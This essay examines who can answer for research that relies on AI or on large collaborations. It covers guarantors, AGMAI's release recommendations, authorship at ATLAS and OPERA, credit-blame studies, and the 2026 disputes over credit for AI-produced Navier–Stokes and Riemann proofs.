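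BMJ still requires every contribution statement to name a guarantor, who takes full responsibility for the paper or for how the team ran the study. The guarantor must have been able to see the data and to decide whether to publish. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, would rely on this role almost entirely. Schuklenk argues that accountability comes from submitting a paper "through a named guarantor", not from having composed it, so editors should judge the work and leave others to investigate who deserves credit. Editors would then no longer have to guess which paragraphs a chatbot wrote, but the guarantor who submits a paper might not know enough to defend it.

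Helgesson and Eriksson doubt that one person can vouch for a large collaboration. Researchers collaborate mainly because they need expertise they lack, so the leader often can't verify what the partners did. Even if the leader could check everything, doing so would slow the work so much that many collaborations would no longer be worthwhile. They therefore want one or more people to be responsible for planning the study and fitting its parts together, but they don't want anyone to take full moral responsibility for what collaborators do.

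This is a good objection to blaming the guarantor for a partner's hidden fraud, but it is weaker if the guarantor's job is to make sure complaints are answered. A guarantor who knows no genetics can still receive a complaint about the genetics, get an explanation from the geneticist, judge whether it addresses the complaint, and publish a correction if it doesn't. This works only if the guarantor can reach someone who knows the answer and is willing to give it.

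Answering for a finding is much harder when it relies on a closed model, whose developer keeps its training data and inner workings private. Suppose a model reads 100,000 chest X-rays and a paper reports how many show signs of a disease. The guarantor has the X-rays, accepts responsibility and decides when to publish, and so appears to meet BMJ's conditions. But the guarantor can't explain why the model classified a particular image as diseased, and the developer has no duty to the journal to do so.

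The guarantor can still test the output. If radiologists reread a random 400 of the images and disagree with the model on 20, the disagreement rate is about 5%, plus or minus roughly two percentage points. The guarantor can then vouch for the count within limits, without knowing how the model works. The test does not show whether the same images were in the model's training data, which could make the model look more accurate than it would be at another hospital. And if the developer withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the original run. One person can reasonably guarantee what they can check independently of the developer. A signature adds little for anything else, and the paper should state what the guarantor could not check.

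### Papers that nobody understands yet

Before AI could write mathematics papers, mathematicians had little need for a formal guarantor, since they expected authors to understand and verify their own proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, extends this expectation to work that uses automated techniques, saying that responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, less than a month after its training began. The Leiden rule is difficult to apply when nobody who could sign a proof understands it.

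The group named in OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI, has nine members, including the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board, and with its agreement they formed an independent group instead and invited the others. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that OpenAI approached them in response to a protest statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have now endorsed. He also concedes that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that AI companies can ignore them.

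AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It draws on more than 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's announcement, and reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected, so this is weaker evidence of what mathematicians want than it may seem from the number of replies. The group first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It then gives advice for laboratories that carry on, and divides their papers into two kinds.

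If a responsible mathematician fully understands a paper, the usual norms apply. That person posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks to explain it. If the people who prompted the AI do not understand its output, the laboratory takes on duties of its own:

- search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
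- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper;
- deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records later changes;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly how much remains unformalised;
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
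- pay for work that helps people understand the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

These recommendations cover a case that the ICMJE's rule does not, in which a paper may be worth publishing although nobody can yet defend it. They also put the burden on the organisation that chose to produce the paper, whereas BMJ, for example, accepts only individual humans as authors. But none of the duties at release requires the laboratory to name a person who will reply to objections, so it could carry out all of them and still leave a mathematician who found a gap in a proof with nobody to write to. The recommendations could easily add a guarantor whose job is to get errors investigated and corrected, and who admits to not understanding the proof.

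OpenAI replied a week later by releasing the manuscripts, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. In several respects it had. It published many Lean proofs, estimates of the computing used, the number of problems it had attempted, and a procedure for revising papers. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, although the group had asked for one with each result. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives.

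OpenAI also said it would keep testing its internal models on mathematics, which it considers important for developing tools that scientists can use. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. That accusation seems fair regarding the group's opening request, but it omits the recommendations that OpenAI followed. The outcome supports Hairer's warning, since the company decided for itself which parts of the advice to accept.

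### Who answers for the twin discovery

Under the ICMJE's rule, all four people who wrote up the drug interaction can be authors if each approves the final version and accepts accountability. The assistant cannot be an author. If the paper appears in a BMJ journal, the trial head is the obvious guarantor, having overseen the research. The trial head would then answer for whether the trial tested the same pattern that the assistant had found. Nobody was responsible for this when the paper listed only CRediT roles.

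A reader might also ask how the assistant decided which patients to count. The four authors have promised to get such questions resolved, so the doctor would have to ask the hospital, which might have to ask the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner signed nothing and could refuse to reply. If the authors investigated as far as they could and published what they learned, they would have kept their promise, but the reader might still have no explanation.

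AGMAI wrote its recommendations for laboratories and mathematics, so they apply to a hospital only by analogy. The trial counts as a paper that a responsible person understands, because the trial head and the statistician can explain how it worked and what it found. In medicine that is normally enough, even if nobody yet knows why the two drugs interact. They would answer for the trial as usual, in a journal and at conferences. But nobody has understood the assistant's original search through the hospital's records, so the recommendations would place the duties for that search on the laboratory.

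OpenAI trained the model, ran it and released the results itself, but no single organisation in the twin case did all three. It makes sense to give each duty to whoever holds the relevant information. The hospital would publish the doctor's prompts and the record of what the assistant tried. The fine-tuner would describe the extra training data, and the developer would identify the version of its model.

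The hospital's part matters most. A pattern in patient records becomes less convincing the more patterns somebody has looked for, whereas a valid proof stays valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. If the assistant used the common 5% threshold for statistical significance to compare 1,000 pairs of drugs that do not interact, about 50 pairs would appear to interact by chance. The doctor may never have seen how many pairs the assistant compared.

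In the twin case, the later trial largely removes this worry because it tested the one interaction on new evidence. Without the trial, there would be no trial head to act as guarantor, and the role would probably go to the doctor, who could not explain the analysis. The doctor could then honestly publish only an unconfirmed pattern, with the hospital's record of the search.

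## What large research collaborations do when thousands sign one paper

Particle physicists have long published papers that no single guarantor could defend. They rely on collective authorship, in which every qualified member of a research collaboration signs its papers. The best-known example is ATLAS, an experiment that records proton collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its 2012 paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors in alphabetical order, as Hoecker recounts in *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (2026), so G. Aad is listed first.

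CMS, the other large experiment that found the Higgs boson, has the same custom. In 2015 the two experiments published a joint measurement of the particle's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. Habgood-Coote notes in *What's the Point of Authors?* that a significant number of them had died by then, and that many had not contributed to the research or read the paper. Rules differ a little between collaborations, such as how long a new member must wait before signing (an example from the German research-integrity site Wissenschaftliche Integrität). Many people on these lists would fail the ICMJE criteria, which require every author to help draft or critically review the paper.

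### Why ATLAS lists everyone

ATLAS (2020) told a European working group studying how large experiments recognise individuals that it treats all its members as "equal shareholders of the data". It reasoned that a published result depends on everyone who builds and calibrates detectors, writes software, simulates collisions and analyses the data. A physicist who spent years calibrating one part of the detector has contributed to every paper that uses it, including papers on subjects they have never studied.

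ATLAS fears that with shorter author lists "often only the last step of the analysis process gets recognised". In 2019 it asked a group of members to consider an exception that would let people publish technical papers based on simulated data under their own names. After four months the group advised against it, because members might turn to quick projects and neglect slow calibration work, and because choosing the names for each paper would cause quarrels. Detector teams can already publish some technical papers with shorter lists if they meet conditions on the use of shared data and tools.

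This is a good argument about credit, and it would also support crediting data providers for AI-produced results, since their work comes early and is easy to forget. But it doesn't show that all 2,932 people could answer for the Higgs paper, because helping to produce the data doesn't enable someone to explain what others did with it.

The list is also less inclusive than the principle suggests. According to Hoecker, ATLAS has about 6,000 members, including 1,300 engineers and technicians, but only about 2,900 scientific authors. More than half of the members do not sign, which shows that even a collaboration that wants to list everybody has to decide who qualifies as an author.

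### What ATLAS keeps behind the list

New members must complete a technical or service task to qualify as authors, which makes it harder to join for the sake of the publications. Anyone who leaves stays on the author list for another year, so that people whose contracts end before a paper appears still get credit for it.

Before construction began, the institutes and their funding agencies signed memoranda of understanding that set out who would deliver what. Agencies mostly promise a working component or service rather than a fixed sum of money, so an agency cannot pay its share and leave others to finish the part. A board of funding agencies, led by CERN, reviews progress and approves the budgets.

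Signing also costs money. Funding agencies split the cost of running ATLAS, about 21 million Swiss francs a year, according to how many authors each has. If all 2,900 authors counted equally, each would cost an agency about 7,200 francs a year, and a country with 100 authors would pay about 724,000. An institute that added a colleague as a favour would therefore increase its funding agency's bill, whereas honorary authorship in medical journals rarely carries such a charge.

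For each ATLAS paper, the collaboration's publications committee appoints an editorial board to review the work. The analysis team writes an internal note listing who did the analysis and what they contributed. A members-only database called GLANCE records every role each person has held in the collaboration. Members who doubt a number in a paper can use these records to find a colleague who can explain it.

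Outsiders can't see the notes or the database. ATLAS opposes publishing the notes because it thinks readers would reward the analysts and overlook those who built and ran the detector, and it worries about creating "a two-tiered system of physicists". It also admits that employers outside the field struggle to judge what its members did, and that technical work on a design is hard to credit if the collaboration chooses a different one. Keeping these records private may help keep credit fairly shared, but it also means an outsider who finds an error has to rely on the collaboration to reply.

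The blogger telescoper objects in *What should it mean to be an author of a scientific paper?* that signing has lost its meaning. In 2023 the preprint server arXiv adopted a policy on AI-generated text under which all authors "individually take full responsibility" for a paper's contents. The blogger doubts that thousands of people can do this when some have not read the paper, and would credit them another way. This is a fair criticism of arXiv's wording, because a physicist who signs an ATLAS paper is vouching for their own part and trusting the collaboration to have checked the others. The value of the signature depends on whether the collaboration did so.

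### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, a collaboration of about 170 people, ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. CERN, 730 kilometres away, sent it a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. In September 2011 OPERA announced that the neutrinos were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. Einstein's special theory of relativity forbids neutrinos from travelling faster than light.

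OPERA estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds from sources such as cables and clocks. Combined in the usual way, as √(6.9² + 7.4²), these give a total uncertainty of about 10.1 nanoseconds, and the neutrinos' lead was six times that. The calculation included only the errors that OPERA knew about, but it persuaded most members that the result was solid enough to publish, according to Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011).

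Others wanted more checks first. After heated discussions, Antonio Ereditato, the spokesperson, proposed posting the paper online and presenting it at seminars before submitting it to a journal. A majority voted in favour. Members then decided individually whether to sign, and about 10 senior people refused, including Caren Hagner and Luca Stanco, who led the groups at Hamburg and Padua. They had not found a mistake, but Hagner was concerned that "there are so many things that people outside can't check".

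OPERA spent the next two months checking its data analysis and relativity calculations. It also repeated the measurement. In the first run, CERN had made the neutrinos with long pulses of protons, so nobody could tell when a particular neutrino had set out. CERN now used pulses of 3 nanoseconds, more than 3,000 times shorter. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from them, and again they seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds early. Hagner now agreed to sign. "We gained much more confidence," Hagner told Reich in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding*.

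It isn't clear how many of the others followed. Gizmodo compared two reports that both put the original number of refusals at 15. OPERA's physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, told *Nature* that most of the 15 had since agreed to sign. A source inside the collaboration told *Science* that only about four had, and that four other people had now refused.

Hagner had good reasons to be reassured, since several groups within OPERA had repeated the statistical analysis and the short pulses had removed a real source of doubt. But both runs used the same clock, and a second measurement with the same faulty equipment will usually repeat the error, however many people analyse it.

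Members found the fault in December when they tested the timing equipment. A GPS receiver above ground sent light pulses down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to the experiment's master clock. The pulses had taken 40,996 nanoseconds to arrive in 2006, and they now took 41,069. Strassler (2012) points out with some astonishment in *OPERA* that nobody had repeated this test since 2007.

Someone had not screwed the fibre fully into its socket. Less light reached the receiver, so the voltage inside took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. The clock ran about 73 nanoseconds behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving that much too early. When members screwed the fibre in properly, the delay returned to 40,994 nanoseconds.

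The clock had a second fault, which worked in the opposite direction. It gained 124 nanoseconds a second, and the pulses reset it every 0.6 seconds. By the end of each cycle it was 74 nanoseconds ahead, which made neutrinos seem late. Most of the neutrinos arrived near the start of a cycle, so the second fault cancelled only a small part of the first error and left about 60 nanoseconds. Commissariat (2012), in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*, suggests that the cable fault alone would have produced a larger error, which the researchers might have found implausible.

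To find out when the trouble began, OPERA compared its records with those of LVD, a neighbouring experiment, using particles from space that had passed through both detectors. There were only about a dozen of these a month. The two clocks had disagreed since the middle of 2008, before OPERA collected any of the data behind its announcement. In July 2012 a corrected version of Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, reported a lead of 6.5 nanoseconds, which is within the margin of error of zero, and Hagner and Stanco both signed this version.

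### Who answered for OPERA's mistake

By then OPERA had new leaders. In March 2012 its collaboration board, which represents the member institutions, held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and Autiero. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that a majority supported the motions, but not the two thirds needed to remove the two men. Gizmodo cites a count of 16 out of 29, which agrees with the 55% that Stanco reported to Physics World. Both men stepped down anyway, Ereditato on 29 March and Autiero the next day.

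The badly fitted fibre was not the reason they resigned. Commissariat (2012) reports in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that, according to Stanco, many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear that the result was preliminary. Ereditato replied that it had been right to release an "uncomfortable" result for others to examine, and later blamed the media for sensationalising it.

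His defence would be stronger if outsiders could have found the error. They could suggest problems with the statistics or the theory, but Strassler observes that nobody outside would have thought to ask whether a fibre was screwed in. Hagner had made much the same point before anyone knew about the fault. The checks the dissenters wanted might not have found it either. One was to time the neutrinos with a different part of the detector, but that part would probably have depended on the same master clock. The check also required careful measurements of the cabling, though, which might have led someone to the fibre.

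Members of the OPERA collaboration traced a false claim to one connector, and the month-by-month data showed roughly when the problem began. This is a good counterexample to Bertolotti's view, in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?* (2017), that it no longer makes sense to look for the accountable origin of a claim shared by hundreds of people. Two members, Maximiliano Sioli and G. Sirri, presented the evidence at a workshop on the collaboration's behalf. The corrected paper explains the fault without identifying who had left the connector in that state.

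The collaboration explained and corrected the error, while two leaders lost their positions over their own decisions. This division seems reasonable because the leaders had chosen when and how to announce the result, and most members had nothing to do with the timing system. Whoever fitted the fibre badly in 2008 made a small mistake that a yearly test would have caught, so the collaboration's failure to run that test was arguably more serious.

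Members' freedom not to sign was useful but limited. Journalists reported the refusals, so the public learned that some people with full access to the experiment had doubts. But a missing name is hard to notice on a list of 174, and the collaboration did not have to explain it in the paper. Readers would have learned more from a short statement of dissent that listed the checks the dissenters wanted.

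### Can anybody vouch for the whole?

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg call research "radically collaborative" when many specialists carry it out in different places and no one person is in charge of all the methods. They argue that such work may have nobody who can vouch for all of it. This is partly because there is so much to know, but also because specialists make many small decisions about how much evidence is enough and which errors are worse, and they may apply different standards without ever discussing them. The finished paper then rests on a mixture of judgments that no one person made or can fully reconstruct.

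OPERA made one such decision when it discarded about 5% of its candidate events because the first signal in each stood apart from the rest and might have been noise. Keeping them could have made the neutrinos appear to arrive too early, but discarding them meant losing some real data. Adam and colleagues explain the choice in the paper, and it was probably right. An experiment with thousands of members makes many such choices, and a spokesperson could not defend each one from personal knowledge.

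Habgood-Coote lists Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg among those who would give up the idea of authorship for some collaborative work. Habgood-Coote proposes replacing authors with contributors, writers, a spokesperson and a guarantor. The paper's first page follows this scheme, naming about 40 contributors but only Habgood-Coote in the other three roles. The scheme would not produce a guarantor who understood everything, but it would suit OPERA quite well, because OPERA's members judged Ereditato mainly on how he had performed as spokesperson.

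Others reply that the group can vouch for a result even when no single member can. *The collective responsibilities of science* argues that science's responsibilities fall mainly on scientific groups, not individual scientists. On this view, readers can trust an ATLAS result because qualified people built each part, others reviewed it, and the collaboration will investigate if something looks wrong. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, notes that several philosophers, including Huebner, deny that a collective can be responsible in itself.

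Readers can get an error explained and corrected, as they did with OPERA, without anyone settling whether a collaboration can be responsible. But in September 2011 a false result passed OPERA's procedures, because the collaboration had repeatedly tested the analysis but had not tested the fibre for four years. A group's procedures can stand in for a person who understands everything only if they also test the parts that everyone takes for granted.

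### How AI developers sign their reports

AI developers have similar problems when they publish reports on new models, and they have no common way of naming contributors. Anthropic publishes the safety reports for its Claude models, called system cards, under the company's name alone. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also gives the company as its author, but lists staff by area of work at the back. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put its company name on its 2025 report on the R1 model and listed contributors in an appendix. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, more than the ATLAS Higgs paper does.

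The initials of the first six given names in Google's author list spell "Gemini", so an outsider can't infer from the order who contributed most. Google shares credit as generously as ATLAS does, but a reader with a question about the training data would learn more from OpenAI's older format, which at least shows who worked on what.

Publishing a report under a company's name shows which organisation is responsible for it, but hides disagreement, because an employee who doubts a safety test has no signature to withhold. Listing every contributor could in principle solve this, as it did at OPERA, but a physicist who refuses to sign usually works for a university outside the collaboration, while an employee who refuses to sign a company report is defying their own employer.

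Hoecker gave the talk on ATLAS in February 2026 to people who build open-source language models, and recommended openness, clear decisions and a neutral institution to host the work. A single AI developer could adopt several of ATLAS's arrangements by sharing internal records among its staff, requiring a review before publication and noting who carried out each test. It would be harder to copy ATLAS's lack of formal line management in the usual sense, or its system of having institutes elect its leaders with one vote each.

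### Could a developer and a deployer sign together?

In the wrong-dose case, the developer and the hospital never dealt with each other, because the fine-tuner stood between them. Someone might propose that the developer and the hospital share responsibility for the assistant's results as ATLAS members do for theirs. The table compares their position with that of two ATLAS institutes.

| What supports a joint signature at ATLAS | The developer and the hospital | Does it hold? |
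|---|---|---|
| Institutes agree in writing what each will deliver | Each may have terms with the fine-tuner, but none with the other | Partly |
| Those who take part share the running costs | The hospital's fees may help pay for the model, but do not depend on who signs | Partly |
| People complete a technical task before they can sign | The developer has not checked whether the hospital can use the model safely | No |
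| Members can look up who did each analysis | Each organisation sees only its own records | No |
| An editorial board reviews the work before publication | Doctors act on doses that the developer never sees | No |
| Members can refuse to sign a result they doubt | The hospital can reject a dose, but the developer does not know about it | Hospital only |
| Institutes elect the leaders and set policy | The hospital can complain or change supplier | No |

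The two conditions that partly hold are about money and paperwork. The conditions that fail would let each party find out what the other had done, or object before anyone relied on it. A patient would therefore learn very little from a joint signature. It might also do harm, because the developer and the hospital could each point to the other's name when neither had the information to check the other's work.

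The companies could close some of these gaps with a contract that requires them to keep records both can read and to name a person at each who will reply to questions. Copying the editorial board would be much harder. An ATLAS paper takes months or years to prepare, whereas a hospital's assistant might recommend hundreds of doses a day, and no joint board could review each one before a doctor used it. The board could instead review the assistant before the hospital introduced it and after each major change, but doctors would still have to decide about individual patients.

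ATLAS also benefits because its members want roughly the same thing. An institute that hides a fault in its detector damages results that its own physicists will sign. A developer that reveals a fault may lose customers or face a lawsuit, and the hospital has similar reasons to keep quiet about removing the pharmacist. Naming both on a result would not change these incentives unless each also lost something when the other hid a problem.

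The mislabelled patient weights resemble OPERA's badly fitted fibre. Both were simple faults in something that all the later work relied on, and doing that work carefully could not correct them. The hospital, like the outside physicists in 2011, could examine the result but not what produced it. It could still have caught the error without the developer's help by comparing the assistant's doses with a standard dosing table. But it would have needed someone with access to the data provider's records to learn that the cause was a column of kilograms headed "pounds".

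## Dividing credit, and why blame follows a different rule

A data provider may deserve blame for selling medical records with mislabelled units, even though doing so takes no skill. Credit for a discovery is harder to earn. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) applies this difference to people who use AI.

*Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), a post by one of the co-authors on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes the core of the argument. A person deserves credit for a good outcome only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice to bring it about. They can deserve blame for a bad outcome just by being reckless or negligent, even if they meant no harm. A language model can remove most of the effort from writing a text or analysing data, which makes credit harder to earn, but using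 one doesn't excuse carelessness, so the standard for blame stays the same.

If a doctor spends three months analyzing patient records and finds a drug interaction, most people would call that an achievement. If an AI assistant finds the same interaction after the doctor types one line, patients benefit just as much, but the doctor has done far less to earn the credit. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an achievement gap, in which useful results appear that no person can claim as an achievement. But if the finding is false and the doctor publishes it without checking, using the assistant does not reduce the doctor's blame.

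The argument is convincing about people who do very little. Its implications are less clear for an expert whose effort came earlier or took another form. A good question may take a minute to type but draw on 20 years of training, and guiding a model through a hard problem can take months. AI use should lower someone's credit only for the part that the AI did, so we still have to find out what the AI did.

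### Robin's blog post

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the public judges people this way. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read one of six versions of a story about a character called Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

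The table shows how far the average rating moved when Robin used AI, compared with writing the post by hand.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because Earp and colleagues discarded the handwriting group's answers there. A programming error had shown that group information about language models before they gave their ratings. The researchers could still compare the two kinds of model in Singapore, where participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised one.

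In all three countries, participants clearly gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand. They explained their low ratings by saying that Robin had shown little effort or creativity, and one American wrote that the model "did all of the work". The personalised model restored most of the lost credit in the UK and the US. In China it restored 5.1 of the 11.8 points lost, which could be chance. Earp and colleagues conclude that people gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand. That is a little too strong, because average credit was lower with the personalised model in every country, and failing to detect a seven-point gap does not show that there is none.

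Blame roughly matched the theory's predictions, except in Britain. Among American and Chinese participants, the differences in blame between using a model and writing by hand were small enough to be chance, but British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model. Nobody predicted the British result, and its cause can't be determined from the study. Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, although this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it. If the difference is real, participants may have assumed that the disinformation came from faults in Robin's own earlier writing.

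Robin skims the post in every version, so the study shows only how people judge a careless user. The samples are also less comparable than they look, because the researchers excluded nearly three in ten of the British and American participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check, but only about one in ten of the Chinese. Participants everywhere gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, but Earp and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because people rated them on different scales.

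A more serious limit for dividing responsibility is that participants rated only Robin. The study didn't ask Americans where the 24.7 points of credit they took away should go. They might have given it to the model's developer, to the people whose writing trained the model, or to no one. A 2020 study of AI-generated art by Ziv Epstein and colleagues did ask about several parties. People who saw the AI as more humanlike divided the credit differently, and describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool also changed the division. Because public opinion shifts with how the AI is described, it is a weak basis for deciding what anyone deserves.

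### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In 2026 mathematicians had to divide credit for AI-produced results among people. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents.

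The strategy came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent several years producing breakdowns with the help of an outside force. Quanta Magazine describes their approach as a radical departure from what most people in the field were doing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up their programme as a private project, using several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In mid-August they obtained a breakdown for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, using a smooth force where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough one. They were still trying to turn a barely readable machine-written proof into a proper paper when OpenAI finished.

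Buckmaster complained about how OpenAI came to work on the problem and how it offered to share the credit. He says the company started after hearing of his progress, and that he knew of almost nobody else trying the forced version. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions. OpenAI staff first told him the model had only been given the problem statement, but during the call he learned that a whole team had been working on it.

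Buckmaster says OpenAI then made two offers. He and Alpöge could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its proof, or Buckmaster alone could write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge the model. He refused both. He also says that someone on the call wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as the headline of *Why would you ruin your career?*. Buckmaster says he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

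OpenAI gives a different history. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. They say neither they nor the agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it. They initially said they could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products had helped improve the models, though they thought it unlikely. OpenAI has since said that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, which Buckmaster says had been running for most of a year.

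*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that there is no evidence that the model was trained on the private work. OpenAI argues that its proof is very different, and that even its Euler result differs because it used no outside force. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents copied a finished argument, but weaker reasons to rule out a borrowed idea, since two very different proofs can share a strategy. Only OpenAI has the records that could settle the question.

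If OpenAI is right that no drafts reached the model, Buckmaster and Alpöge still made a difference, because the rumour about them prompted the effort. The rumour was partly false, since they had solved the forced Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. Prompting someone to try a problem deserves a mention, but not a share of the credit for the proof. OpenAI gave them that mention and recognized that they were first on forced Euler. If their drafts did shape the model, Buckmaster and Alpöge deserve credit for the ideas, even if nobody at OpenAI knew where those ideas had come from.

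In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász suggests that a language model with a conversation in its training data is a bit like a mathematician who hears an idea in conversation, forgets the conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He stresses that he is not claiming this happened here. He also wants to separate complaints about competition from complaints about attribution, which seems right. Racing a rival after hearing a rumour may be unattractive, but mathematicians did it long before AI. Using a rival's unpublished ideas without credit would be wrong even if there were no race.

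OpenAI's published account largely supports Buckmaster on the amount of human input, because it describes staff doing much the same work as the head of a research team. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and set them easier problems as well. When the agents solved one of these, the unforced Euler problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and fed them back to the agents.

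The paper credits none of these people by name, since its only listed author is "OPENAI". *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that readers therefore can't separate the origin of the strategy from the work of OpenAI's staff or the role of the agents. The essay also praises Buckmaster for describing a chain of contributions and crediting others with the founding ideas.

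Specialists did credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites them and Fan Zheng, and that its proof follows a closely related strategy. But only people who read the paper see a citation, and newspaper headlines credited OpenAI with the result. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

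*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter accusing AI laboratories of putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, attributing them and passing on understanding.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, a claim about how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a known formula. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, and this time the person who had worked with the AI described who did what.

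Alpöge's own part began long before Claude existed. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as writing that, as a student, he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. Later, he decided to combine two ideas from a much simpler "toy" problem and steered Claude to a setting where the real problem resembled the toy one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in the part of the note that appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

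Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had already proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a different setting, known as function fields. One proof, by Stepanov, uses multiplicity, which means counting the same zero several times. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to *X* needs a chain of length √*X*, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

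Anthropic employs Alpöge and gains from praise of Claude, so readers may want to discount some of the enthusiasm. But he gave away credit that he could easily have kept. His note's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants and ends 41 days later, so a rival company's result seems to belong in the history of the proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks many people gave the AI too much credit. He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He also points to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. Alpöge and Claude relied on it heavily, but few of its contributors are likely to appear in any account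 of the discovery.

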